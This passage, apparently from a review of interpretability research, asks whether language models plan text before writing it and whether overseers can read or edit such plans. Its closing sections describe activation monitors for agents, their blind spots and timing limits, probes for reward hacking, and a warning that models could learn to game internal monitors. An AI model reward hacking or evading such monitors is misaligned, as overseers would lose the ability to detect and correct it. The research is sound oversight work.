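Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the model uses what the probe finds. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, had each model add an animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama 3 8B, the only model both studies used, their probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, similar to the original result. The probe came close to 0.6 on two of the Qwen3 models and stayed below 0.5 on the others.

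The causal test paired each prompt with another that had produced a different animal. It replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, at every layer, and then the model wrote its story. If the activations at that token determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

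This is strong evidence that the last token alone does not hold the decision, even though a probe there can predict it. The patch left the rest of the prompt in place, so the model could still have worked out a suitable animal from the opening sentence. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the relevant features might be spread across several places, in which case a researcher would have to change all of them.

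One objection is that the model may not plan the animal at all, because the words before it are so generic. One continuation includes "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those adjectives before settling on a fox. This argument is weaker than the patching result. A writer can decide on a fox and still describe it in general terms, and a content plan often doesn't affect the wording before an item. Checking for backward planning is a good test for a rhyme, but it could miss a decision about which facts to include.

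### A length that the request states

Length is convenient to study because a program can measure it exactly. Settling the length first would also mean that a model was doing something that was difficult for the STOP leaflet system, which could only estimate length from its plan.

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of training to teach models to write a requested number of words. In one, the model writes a response and receives a smaller reward the further the response is from the requested length. In the other, the model is given its own response and has to state how many words the response contains. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average deviation from the requested length on one benchmark fell from 31% to 11%.

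Zhang and colleagues looked for a length plan by training linear probes to predict the length of the finished response from activations at the first generated token. The correlation was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. It was highest in the model trained with LARFT, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better planning.

The 100 prompts in this experiment came from a benchmark of length instructions and requested responses of 128 to 512 words. A probe could therefore predict a response's length by reading the requested length from the activations. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the probe predict the actual length, but the problem remains because the actual and requested lengths are close whenever a model follows the instruction. This also biases the results in favour of LARFT. If training makes a model follow the instruction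 more closely, the requested length predicts the actual length better, and the correlation rises even if the model plans no more than before. A fairer test would check whether the probe can predict how far a response will miss the requested length.

Another of their experiments suggests that representing length and controlling it are separate abilities. Training a model only to count the words in finished texts hardly changed how well it followed length instructions. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers then added the reward for correct length, the models that had learned to count scored an average of 3.9 points higher than models trained with the reward alone.

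### Decoding the next paragraph

A probe for animals or length tests for one attribute the researcher chose in advance. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph. They had Llama 3.2 3B write articles on many subjects and recorded the activations at each blank line between paragraphs. Two decoders then turned these activations into text.

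The continuation decoder needs no training. A fresh copy of the model receives a prompt containing only a paragraph break, the saved activations replace the ones at the break, and the model generates text from there. The autoencoder version uses SONAR, an existing system that compresses text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn it back into text. The researchers trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to predict the SONAR vector of the real next paragraph from the saved activations.

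The researchers compared the results with the real paragraph using cosine similarity between text embeddings, which is higher for texts with similar meanings. A language model also graded the subject and the details. As baselines, they had the model write from either an empty prompt or only the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Same or related subject area | Shares some supporting facts |
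|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Empty prompt and five real tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Both decoders recovered roughly as much about the next paragraph as its first five tokens would reveal. A paragraph's opening words often name its subject, and the activations carried a similar amount of information about that subject. This does not mean that the model plans five tokens ahead.

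Little detail came through in the examples. One real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The autoencoder decoder produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the continuation decoder produced a template with gaps for the year, place and field. For a paragraph about migraine triggers, the autoencoder decoder's text was about managing migraines and the continuation decoder's was about sleep. An overseer reading these outputs would have had some idea of the next paragraph's topic and form, but could not have approved or rejected any of its claims.

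These results do not distinguish a plan from the context either. The activations at the break were computed from the earlier paragraphs, which the baselines did not receive. If three paragraphs of an article are about migraines, the fourth probably will be too, so the decoders may have recovered the subject of the article so far. Pochinkov and colleagues did not compare the decoders with a program that predicts the next paragraph from the preceding text. They say more research is needed on whether these signals affect the model's output.

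The closest thing to a document plan that the researchers tested was an outline of the whole text. A larger model summarised each article as a short list of points, and the researchers trained a linear map to predict that outline's SONAR vector from the activations just after the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the original at least moderately in subject, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with it. One article was about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, and the decoded outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs". An outline on student debt turned into a long repetition of the phrase "Increased Expenditure".

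Even the match in subject is weak evidence of a plan, because each prompt gave the title of the piece and a vague list of topics to cover. The lack of detail is more informative, though it has several possible causes. A model with 3 billion parameters may not form an outline, or a linear map may fail to recover it. SONAR was built for sentences, so its vectors may not preserve a numbered list of points.

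### When the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when information about a new topic appears. They had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the continuation decoder at each token around the break. Across 20 pairs, the decoded text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers describe the model as fairly short-sighted, forming its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

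The researchers had chosen both topics, so the low figure before the break does not mean the second topic was undecided. If the topics were in the prompt, the model could look up the second one through attention when needed. Most models in the couplet experiments handled rhymes this way, returning to the rhyme word instead of carrying the rhyme forward. An overseer watching only the current token could then miss content the model was certain to write.

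A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the break prompts the model to retrieve the next topic. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced other tokens near the boundary with a paragraph break and decoded the activations there. When the break was moved five tokens earlier, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with the 0.12 normally found before the boundary. The effect varied widely between cases, and they conclude that a break can trigger such a plan but does not do so in general.

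### Horizons and alternative branches

All of these probes and decoders learn from examples, so some of what they recover may come from their own training. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the mutual information between two parts of a model's computation instead. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

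```
I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b  p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]
```

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are independent, because *p*(*a*, *b*) then equals *p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*) and every logarithm is zero. Raw activations contain too many numbers for this calculation, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a compression network that assigns each block of activations to one of a limited set of codes, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. Here A was the code for everything the model had computed while reading the prompt, and B was the code for its final-layer state at a later token. Because the values depend on the compression, they compare them only within one experiment.

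The experiments used small models trained on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The information about later states in the model's computation on the prompt fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In the second, the model read a shuffled list of connections in a graph and wrote a path from a start node to a goal. For short paths, its computation on the prompt held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The second node is next to the goal, so this would make sense if the model worked backwards.

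How far ahead a model looks therefore seems to depend on what the task requires. This fits the earlier finding that a small transformer computes sines for later use when its task rewards doing so. With ordinary next-token training, the models here found a correct path for 92% of the short graphs and 60% of the long ones, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to look ahead on graphs of a different design.

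Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common, so the researchers could test whether a model that wrote one correct path had also computed something about the other. They measured how much information the model's computation on the prompt held about the unused correct path, then divided that by the amount it held about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. With training to predict several tokens at once, it was 6.29 and 1.82.

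This comparison is better controlled than most because all three paths were in the prompt, so a model that only stored its input should have held similar information about the decoy and the unused path. A ratio above one suggests that the model had begun to separate correct paths from incorrect ones before answering. The researchers did not change any activations to test whether the model uses this information. Small networks trained on graphs may also behave differently from models that write prose.

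If larger models also keep alternatives, their activations become harder to interpret. Old data-to-text planners sometimes ranked many candidate plans, and an overseer who found a rejected one in memory would have been wrong to expect it in the text. Similarly, a monitor that detected a harmful option inside a language model could wrongly predict that the model would write it.

### Plans that change during writing

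A reading taken at the start can also become out of date. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* proposes a reason why early activations predict later text poorly. It treats the model as if it were inferring a whole response *s* from a prompt *I*:

```
P(s | I)  ∝  P(I | s) · P(s)
```

The first factor is how well a response fits this particular prompt, and the second is the model's prior, meaning the responses it tends to give in that domain. A prompt written by a person differs from the model's own style, so the theory holds that the model's interpretation of it is uncertain at first and the model relies more on its prior. As the model's own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the fit to the prompt counts for more. The plan would then shift early in the response and settle later.

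The researchers tested this by asking two models to list 60 guesses of the heights of random British adults. They collected 69 lists, each beginning with a different number, and measured how well activations predicted the token eight places later. As the lists grew, the share of variance explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and approached 1.0 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Either a settled plan or repetition could produce this pattern. The models always output their most probable token, which can lead to repetition, and a list that repeats itself is easy to predict at any distance. Each regression also used several thousand activation values to fit only 69 examples, which makes very high scores less impressive.

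In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Their first numbers tended to be too low, and later ones moved towards the correct average. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the researchers gave it a list it had generated itself, the first number averaged 9.4, as the theory predicts. But when the true average was −30, Llama's own list made the bias slightly worse. For Qwen, no difference between the two kinds of list was statistically significant.

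The theory offers another explanation for the drop in accuracy that Dong and colleagues found mid-response, since a probe's reading of an early plan would become wrong once the model changed that plan. The researchers note that they have not tested the theory on free text. If it applies there, an overseer would need to take new readings as the response developed rather than rely on one from the end of the prompt.

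### Separating a plan from a request

Researchers can remove the effect of the request by giving the model the same request many times. Suppose a model writes 100 different forecasts from one table, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and 40 of them mention the wind. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in all 100 runs, so they can affect how likely a forecast is to mention the wind but cannot determine which forecasts will. A commitment to mention it can exist only after the model has written at least one token and the runs have begun to differ.

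To settle whether a model decides to include the wind in a weather forecast before mentioning it, a researcher would compare a run that goes on to mention the wind with one that does not. Before either run reaches the wind, the researcher would copy activations from the first into the second, at a position after the request, and let the second continue without further interference. If the second forecast then mentions the wind, and the words already written in the two runs do not explain it, the activations carried a decision about content. Copying activations from a third run that also omits the wind would show how often it appears by chance.

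Such a test must also distinguish the intended change from other changes, as Hanna and Ameisen did with their animals. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies agents choosing an action, intervenes where a probe can easily read how settled the choice is, and likewise counts changes to the target action separately from other changes.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, carried out part of this programme. They had each of four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model, GPT-6 Sol, marked the main events in each story and labelled them by whether they changed a character's thoughts or feelings, the relations between characters, the outside world, or more than one of these. In a sample of 30 stories, 92% of the events were accepted by at least two of the three human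 annotators.

At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events. The researchers compared it with two kinds of baseline, one that always predicted each label's overall frequency and one that used a separate model's embedding of the story so far. The scores below are for the next event and use average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a probe ranks true cases above false ones.

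| Model | Probe's score | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The probes reliably beat both main text predictors only for the next event. Beyond that, the activations gave no clear advantage over what a reader could infer from the story so far. The probes did beat label frequency for at least four events ahead in every model, so without the text predictors, the models would have appeared to plan about a third of an average story ahead.

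The activations' advantage over the text predictors in predicting the next event is the best sign in this literature that a model has settled some content before its text reveals it. Events were 344 characters apart on average, or a few sentences. The result is still uncertain because an embedding from another model may discard details that matter for predicting the plot. Embeddings of only the most recent text did better than the main text predictors in three of the four models, but still worse than the activations.

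Jung and colleagues then used the probe for changes in relationships as a steering direction. In OLMo, adding this direction raised the proportion of such events and subtracting it lowered the proportion, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. The same method did not control these events in Gemma, even though Gemma's activations gave the best predictions. The probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether steering would work.

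The steering was active from the last token of the prompt through every later token. This constant push towards relationships could fill a story with quarrels and friendships even if the model never planned an event in advance. The experiment shows that researchers can influence the mix of content in one model. To edit a plan, an overseer would need a single change to an early decision to carry through to the text, and the experiment does not show that this happens.

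On present evidence, the request and the text so far explain most of what probes have found about topic, length and later events. Probes could still help an overseer, since a good prediction is useful whatever its source. But if the information is already in the text, a classifier that reads the prompt might predict just as well with less effort, and it would work on models whose activations are private. Probing the model is worth the extra effort only where it reveals something that the text does not, and so far it has done this only for the general type of the next event.

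Most of these experiments also had the models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Many current models do write it out, and they may do some of the selection and ordering there. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares responses with such reasoning turned on and off. Where the setting changed whether a response met an instruction, the researchers patched activations from prompt processing and had the model write the whole response again. This restored success less often for instructions that require planning than for those that require precision. They consider this consistent with the model doing some planning after processing the prompt, while it writes its reasoning.

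## Whether the stages run in order through the layers

A model could anticipate rhymes and story events without working in stages. A transformer's layers always run in the same sequence, so researchers have looked in them for an order like the pipeline's, with early layers determining what to say and later layers how to say it.

Evidence that the stages run in order through the layers has to show that particular layers do particular kinds of work, and that this work follows the pipeline's order. One-way flow through the layers is not evidence for that order, because layer 20 can't affect layer 10 at the same token, whatever the layers compute.

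### A pipeline for reading

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 to analyse text rather than write it. It was trained to fill gaps in passages using the words on both sides. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compares BERT's layers with the steps of older language-analysis programs. Those programs labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the grammar, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then worked out which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

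The researchers trained probes for eight such tasks and calculated where in the network each task belonged, in two ways:

```
centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ  ℓ · s(ℓ)
expected layer    = Σ_ℓ  ℓ · Δ(ℓ)  /  Σ_ℓ Δ(ℓ)
```

The centre of gravity uses a probe that receives a weighted mixture of all the layers, and *s*(ℓ) is the weight it learns for layer ℓ. The expected layer uses a series of probes, each of which receives one more layer than the last, and Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 20, 10 and 10 points and no other layer helps, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 10) / 40 = 1.75.

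On average, the tasks appeared in the traditional order, from part of speech to coreference, but individual sentences often departed from it. In a sports report about a player who "smoked" Toronto, the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the team, only after identifying it as the thing being smoked, so a later step seems to have corrected an earlier one.

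*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but its closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging did not support a neatly ordered pipeline. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original evidence and found that it did not conclusively support a separation by layer. Using a probe that also accounted for token position, stage of training and random seed, they found stronger regularities than depth alone could explain. The average order in BERT is therefore at best suggestive evidence that the stages run in order through the layers.

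Even if the pipeline in BERT were undisputed, it would not show how a model writes, because generation goes from content to words, the reverse of analysis. The BERT probes also label words already in the input, while a writing model has to choose words that are not there yet. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) has the same limit. It compared nine language models with human brain responses to words and found that deeper layers corresponded to later moments in the response, but those responses came from understanding words rather than producing them.

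A model such as Llama or Claude has to interpret the text so far and produce the next token in a single pass, so one might expect the early layers to turn words into meaning and the late layers to turn meaning back into words.

### Removing and swapping layers

Removing the document structuring module from an old weather-report generator would leave the later modules with nothing to work on. Removing a layer from a transformer usually does much less damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

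Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Damage to the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and some models also failed when the last two layers were swapped. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of these layers' operations can run in either order.

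Combining these results with other measurements, the researchers proposed that models predict a token in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention falls mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up the meaning of words in context | Probes that tell a river bank from a bank that was robbed do best near the middle |
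| Prediction ensembling | Turn this meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last layers |

The interventions rule out a pipeline in which every layer is a necessary step, but not one in which each stage covers many layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, swapping layers 20 and 21 would probably leave both inside the same stage. Moving a whole block of middle layers to the end would test the order of the stages much more directly.

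The four stages also cover less than the old pipeline, because they describe how a model gets from the text so far to the next token. They include something like lexicalisation but nothing like document structuring. Lad and colleagues offer the stages as a hypothesis, based on averages over many tokens, and different kinds of token may go through the layers differently.

### Meaning before wording

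The multilingual experiments give clearer evidence of order, because a model that writes in several languages can express one meaning in different words. If it computes the meaning first, the activations in its middle layers should be similar across languages, and only those in its last layers should differ.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. They used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and converts it to token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer:

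```
p(ℓ) = softmax( U · norm( h(ℓ) ) )
```

Here *U* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur", and the model had to supply the Chinese for "flower".

In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly and passed the English word's only in about the last five layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

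Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that Llama 2's middle layers represent a concept in a language-neutral form, which happens to lie closer to English words than to others. The alternative is that the model thinks in English and translates at the end, which is plausible because English made up about 90% of its training text. The logit lens shows only the tokens nearest to a representation, so a language-neutral representation of a flower could show up as "flower".

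Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same request in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The circuits were similar, and 20 of the 27 features in their shared parts were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

| Part replaced | Where its features were | Replacement | Result |
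|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (opposite) | Middle layers, at the last token | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand (small) | Early layers, at the word "small" | Features for heat, from "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | First few layers, at the last token | Features for another language | The same answer in the new language |

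The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features needed about four times their normal strength to have an effect, so the experiment pushed the model well outside its usual range.

A broader comparison used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. The middle layers were still somewhat biased towards English. Features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, and those words depended more on language-specific features near the output.

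These results fit the classic order in one respect, since the model represents what a word should mean before it selects the word. But they also show parts of the computation running in parallel. Haiku's language features were active in the first few layers, before the features for "opposite". They acted separately on the output at the end, while other features worked out the answer. An old multilingual system would have used the language mainly in its last modules.

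### Which words settle first

In the classic order, a program chooses content words such as "rain" before the realiser adds grammatical words such as "the" and "with". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found something closer to the reverse in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation became predictable in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers measured this with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first adjusts each layer's vector with a trained linear map.

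Part of this difference comes from how common the words are. After Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens in the language made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses, a pattern Gupta and colleagues call "guess-then-refine". A network that guesses "the" everywhere in its early layers will be right whenever the answer is "the", even without any grammatical planning.

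The finding also compares tokens at different positions. It shows that a typical "the" takes fewer layers than a typical noun, but not that the model chose the "the" in a phrase before it chose the noun. When the article depends on the noun, the noun can come first, as it did when Qwen3 14B used "accountant" to choose "an". The two results may be compatible, since the model's default "a" resembles an early guess based on frequency, which information about the noun has to override.

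Researchers tested the order of the stages causally on multiple-choice questions. The tuned lens indicated that the models first moved the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and then chose among them. To check this, the researchers inserted activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" while Pythia was answering an A-to-D question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition to choosing among the answers.

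So the model narrowed down the wording of its answer before it settled the content, which is the opposite of the pipeline's order. This is still a clear case of that reversal, although the task encourages it, because the prompt lists the possible answers and the worked examples show their form.

### Length, topic and the layers that hold them

In their probing experiments on whole responses, Dong and colleagues also compared layers. They found that probes for structural attributes (the length of a response and the number of reasoning steps) did poorly in the early layers, best in the middle ones and somewhat worse near the end. Probes for content attributes, such as the animal in a story, did best in later layers. Attributes such as whether the answer would be correct were about equally easy to predict from every layer after the first few.

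This is only tentative evidence that the first two stages of the pipeline are reversed, with structure ahead of content, because a probe for length or number of steps doesn't measure the order of the content or its grouping. The animal is also a single item that may correspond to a single word, so its late peak could reflect word choice as much as content determination. The profile also differs between studies. Hanna and Ameisen's probe for the animal did about equally well at every layer of Llama 3 8B except the first.

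The layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is also poor evidence of when a decision forms, because a probe does best where the information is easiest to read, which may be several layers after the model computed it. If length is easiest to read at layer 15 and the animal at layer 25, the model might still have settled both at layer 10, or settled the animal first.

Pochinkov and colleagues combined activations from two runs of a 42-layer model to find the layers that hold the next paragraph's topic. Both runs asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about polycystic kidney disease in the first run and monster trucks in the second. At the break between the paragraphs, they took the activations for the layers up to some point from one run and the rest from the other. They then decoded each combination in an otherwise empty prompt and measured which topic the generated text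 resembled.

Changing which run supplied the first 25 layers shifted the similarity score by less than 0.05. Changing layers 25 to 35 shifted it by 0.15 to 0.25, which places the topic roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the model. The last layer shifted it by about another 0.1, which the researchers attribute to that layer's direct influence on the first word. The test used only this one pair of prompts.

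The topic of a paragraph shows most clearly here in the later layers, although in a pipeline it would be one of the earliest decisions. Researchers could steer the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B best about half to two-thirds of the way through the layers, which is earlier than where the topic shows most clearly. The models and methods differ, so this does not establish that topics generally form later than rhymes. There is no sign that topic, order and wording occupy successive bands of layers.

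### Early in the layers and early in the text

The layers run again for every token, so an early layer doesn't correspond to an early point in the text. In the weekend forecast, the model finishes wording Saturday's weather before its first layer processes any token of the sentence about Sunday. The old pipeline would have selected Sunday's sunshine as content before wording anything.

If the model chooses to mention the sunshine only when it reaches the second sentence, that choice comes after the wording of the first, even if it happens in a lower layer. A decision made in layer 35 at the end of the prompt comes before any of the response is worded. Dong and colleagues took all their layer profiles at the end of the prompt, so even the highest-layer peaks precede the first word of the response. The profiles may show how the model prepares its first token, but not stages of writing that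 follow one another through the document.

Multi-word answers, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, show how depth and position interact. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of such answers became predictable only in deep layers, while the later tokens became predictable in much earlier layers. When the model predicts the later tokens, the first token is already part of the input, so the early layers can use it straight away. In effect, late layers settle the answer when the model predicts "New", and early layers complete it when the model predicts "York".

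The layers also differ in how much they affect later tokens. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. They skipped one layer at every position up to a chosen point and recorded how the computation changed at the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the first half had a substantial effect on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second half was still just as important for the token the model was predicting at the time.

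The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the probabilities for the next token. If this holds for ordinary prose, the computation behind a lasting plan should happen mainly in the first half. That seems to conflict with the finding that the paragraph topic showed up in layers 25 to 35 of 42. But Csordás and colleagues removed what one layer added, whereas the hybrids replaced the entire residual stream, including what earlier layers had added. A model could compute the topic in its first half, keep it in the stream, and have later tokens read it from a deeper layer.

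A plan that first appears partway through the layers can directly affect only the layers above that point at later tokens. If the topic first appears at layer 25 of the paragraph break, the first 25 layers at the next position cannot use it, unless it can be inferred from the words already written. In the old pipeline, by contrast, every module after the document planner could use the finished plan.

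A model sometimes works in ordered steps within a single token. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas, which then activated features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these steps. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the sum on one path and worked out the last digit on another, then combined the results.

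It is less clear that models use their layers to build longer sequences of this kind. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, the depth that mattered was about the same for easy and hard problems, and for questions with few or many steps. They had expected harder problems to need deeper computation, with later steps in later layers. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the network, with no sign that the model dealt with them one after another. When the researchers trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar work over more layers, without adding new stages.

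The layers therefore produce one token in a rough order, first reading the context, then representing a meaning, then choosing a word. This order matches the end of the classic pipeline, where a program turns a message into language. The experiments have not found an equivalent order for selecting and arranging the content of a whole text. An overseer who read only the middle layers at the current token might learn the next word's meaning shortly before the model chose the word. To learn about a later sentence, the overseer would need to read a token position where the model had already settled that sentence's content, and choosing a particular layer would not guarantee that.

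## Reading and editing a plan inside the model

An overseer could read a model's latent plan as a warning of what it will write, or edit the plan to change the text. A reading that predicts the text well enough to serve as a warning may still be useless for editing, as Jung and colleagues found when they tried to steer Gemma's stories.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring a model from the inside means repeating a few steps while it writes:

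1. Choose a token position and layer, such as the end of the prompt or a paragraph break.
2. Read the activation there with a probe or some other reader.
3. Compare the reading with a threshold, or send it to a person or another program to judge.
4. Let the model continue, steer it or stop it, then move to the next position.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, names automated safeguards and human review as the responses that a detection can trigger.

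An overseer who reads the plan at the end of the prompt can still block the whole response, because the model has not started writing it. But one prompt can lead to many responses, so the overseer can only estimate the risk of a bad one. Later readings are about the response the model is actually writing, but part of it may already have reached the user. A system can avoid this by holding the text back until the check is finished, which makes the user wait. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service), the obvious time to read the plan is just before each tool call.

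The computation required limits how often a system can run the loop. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per activation. A natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, writes about 500 tokens for each one, so describing every token of a 1,000-token response would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. A system could sensibly run a probe at every token and a slower method wherever the probe raises an alarm. OpenAI appears to do something similar. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, its activation classifiers check every token the model samples and escalate worrying signals for deeper investigation.

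### Signals before the first word

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether activations at the end of a request reveal what an agent will need to carry it out. They labelled each request for three properties: whether it needs information from outside the model, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything in the outside world. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one has all three.

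The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, where guessing would score 12.5%. The models did much worse when the researchers showed them four examples and asked them to classify the same requests in words. An overseer would therefore learn more from the probes than from asking these models, although the probes were trained on far more examples than the models were shown.

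Another 220 requests contained misleading wording. For example, one asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a live stock check, but the request already states that the report lists 44 cables. On these requests, the probes beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by 20 to 24 percentage points, so they detected more than keywords. However, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label each misleading request from its text alone, and kept only requests that passed this check. A strong model can evidently get the same information without access to the activations.

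These labels also describe the request, not the agent's plan. The researchers' rules classify "find a hotel" as changing nothing in the outside world, even if the user intends to book a room later. If an agent were about to book a room without permission, a probe that correctly classified the request as a search would give no warning. The system could still use the label to check permissions, blocking any payment or deletion when the user has asked only for information.

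Other probes read the agent's internal state just before it uses a tool. *Rogue AI agents*, whose author helped build these probes, reports that they judged whether a tool call was necessary with 75.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B, and judged the call's risk with 90.3% and 88.5% accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading when risky calls are rare, because a classifier that always answered "harmless" would score 90% if nine calls in ten were harmless. The author also asks whether the probes partly recover evidence already in the text, and warns that models may learn to game an internal monitor that decides whether they can be deployed.

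Probes that predict a wrong answer, like those of Dong and colleagues, could be used to send difficult questions to a person, whether or not the probes detect a plan. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and that its probes can detect it in real time. A signal that appears during the cheating could be used to stop an agent from continuing, but it may come too late to prevent the first step.

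### Features and circuits

Features cover many more concepts than a probe does, but Hanna and Ameisen needed to know the planned word before they could find its features automatically. Their program looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and either promoted that word or had it in five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly. An overseer would not know the word in advance, so they would have to search all the active features for anything suspicious.

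An active feature is also ambiguous. The planning features in Qwen3 seemed to represent a word in general, not specifically a plan to write it. An active feature for "accountant" might therefore mean that the model is about to write the word, or only that the text is about accountants.

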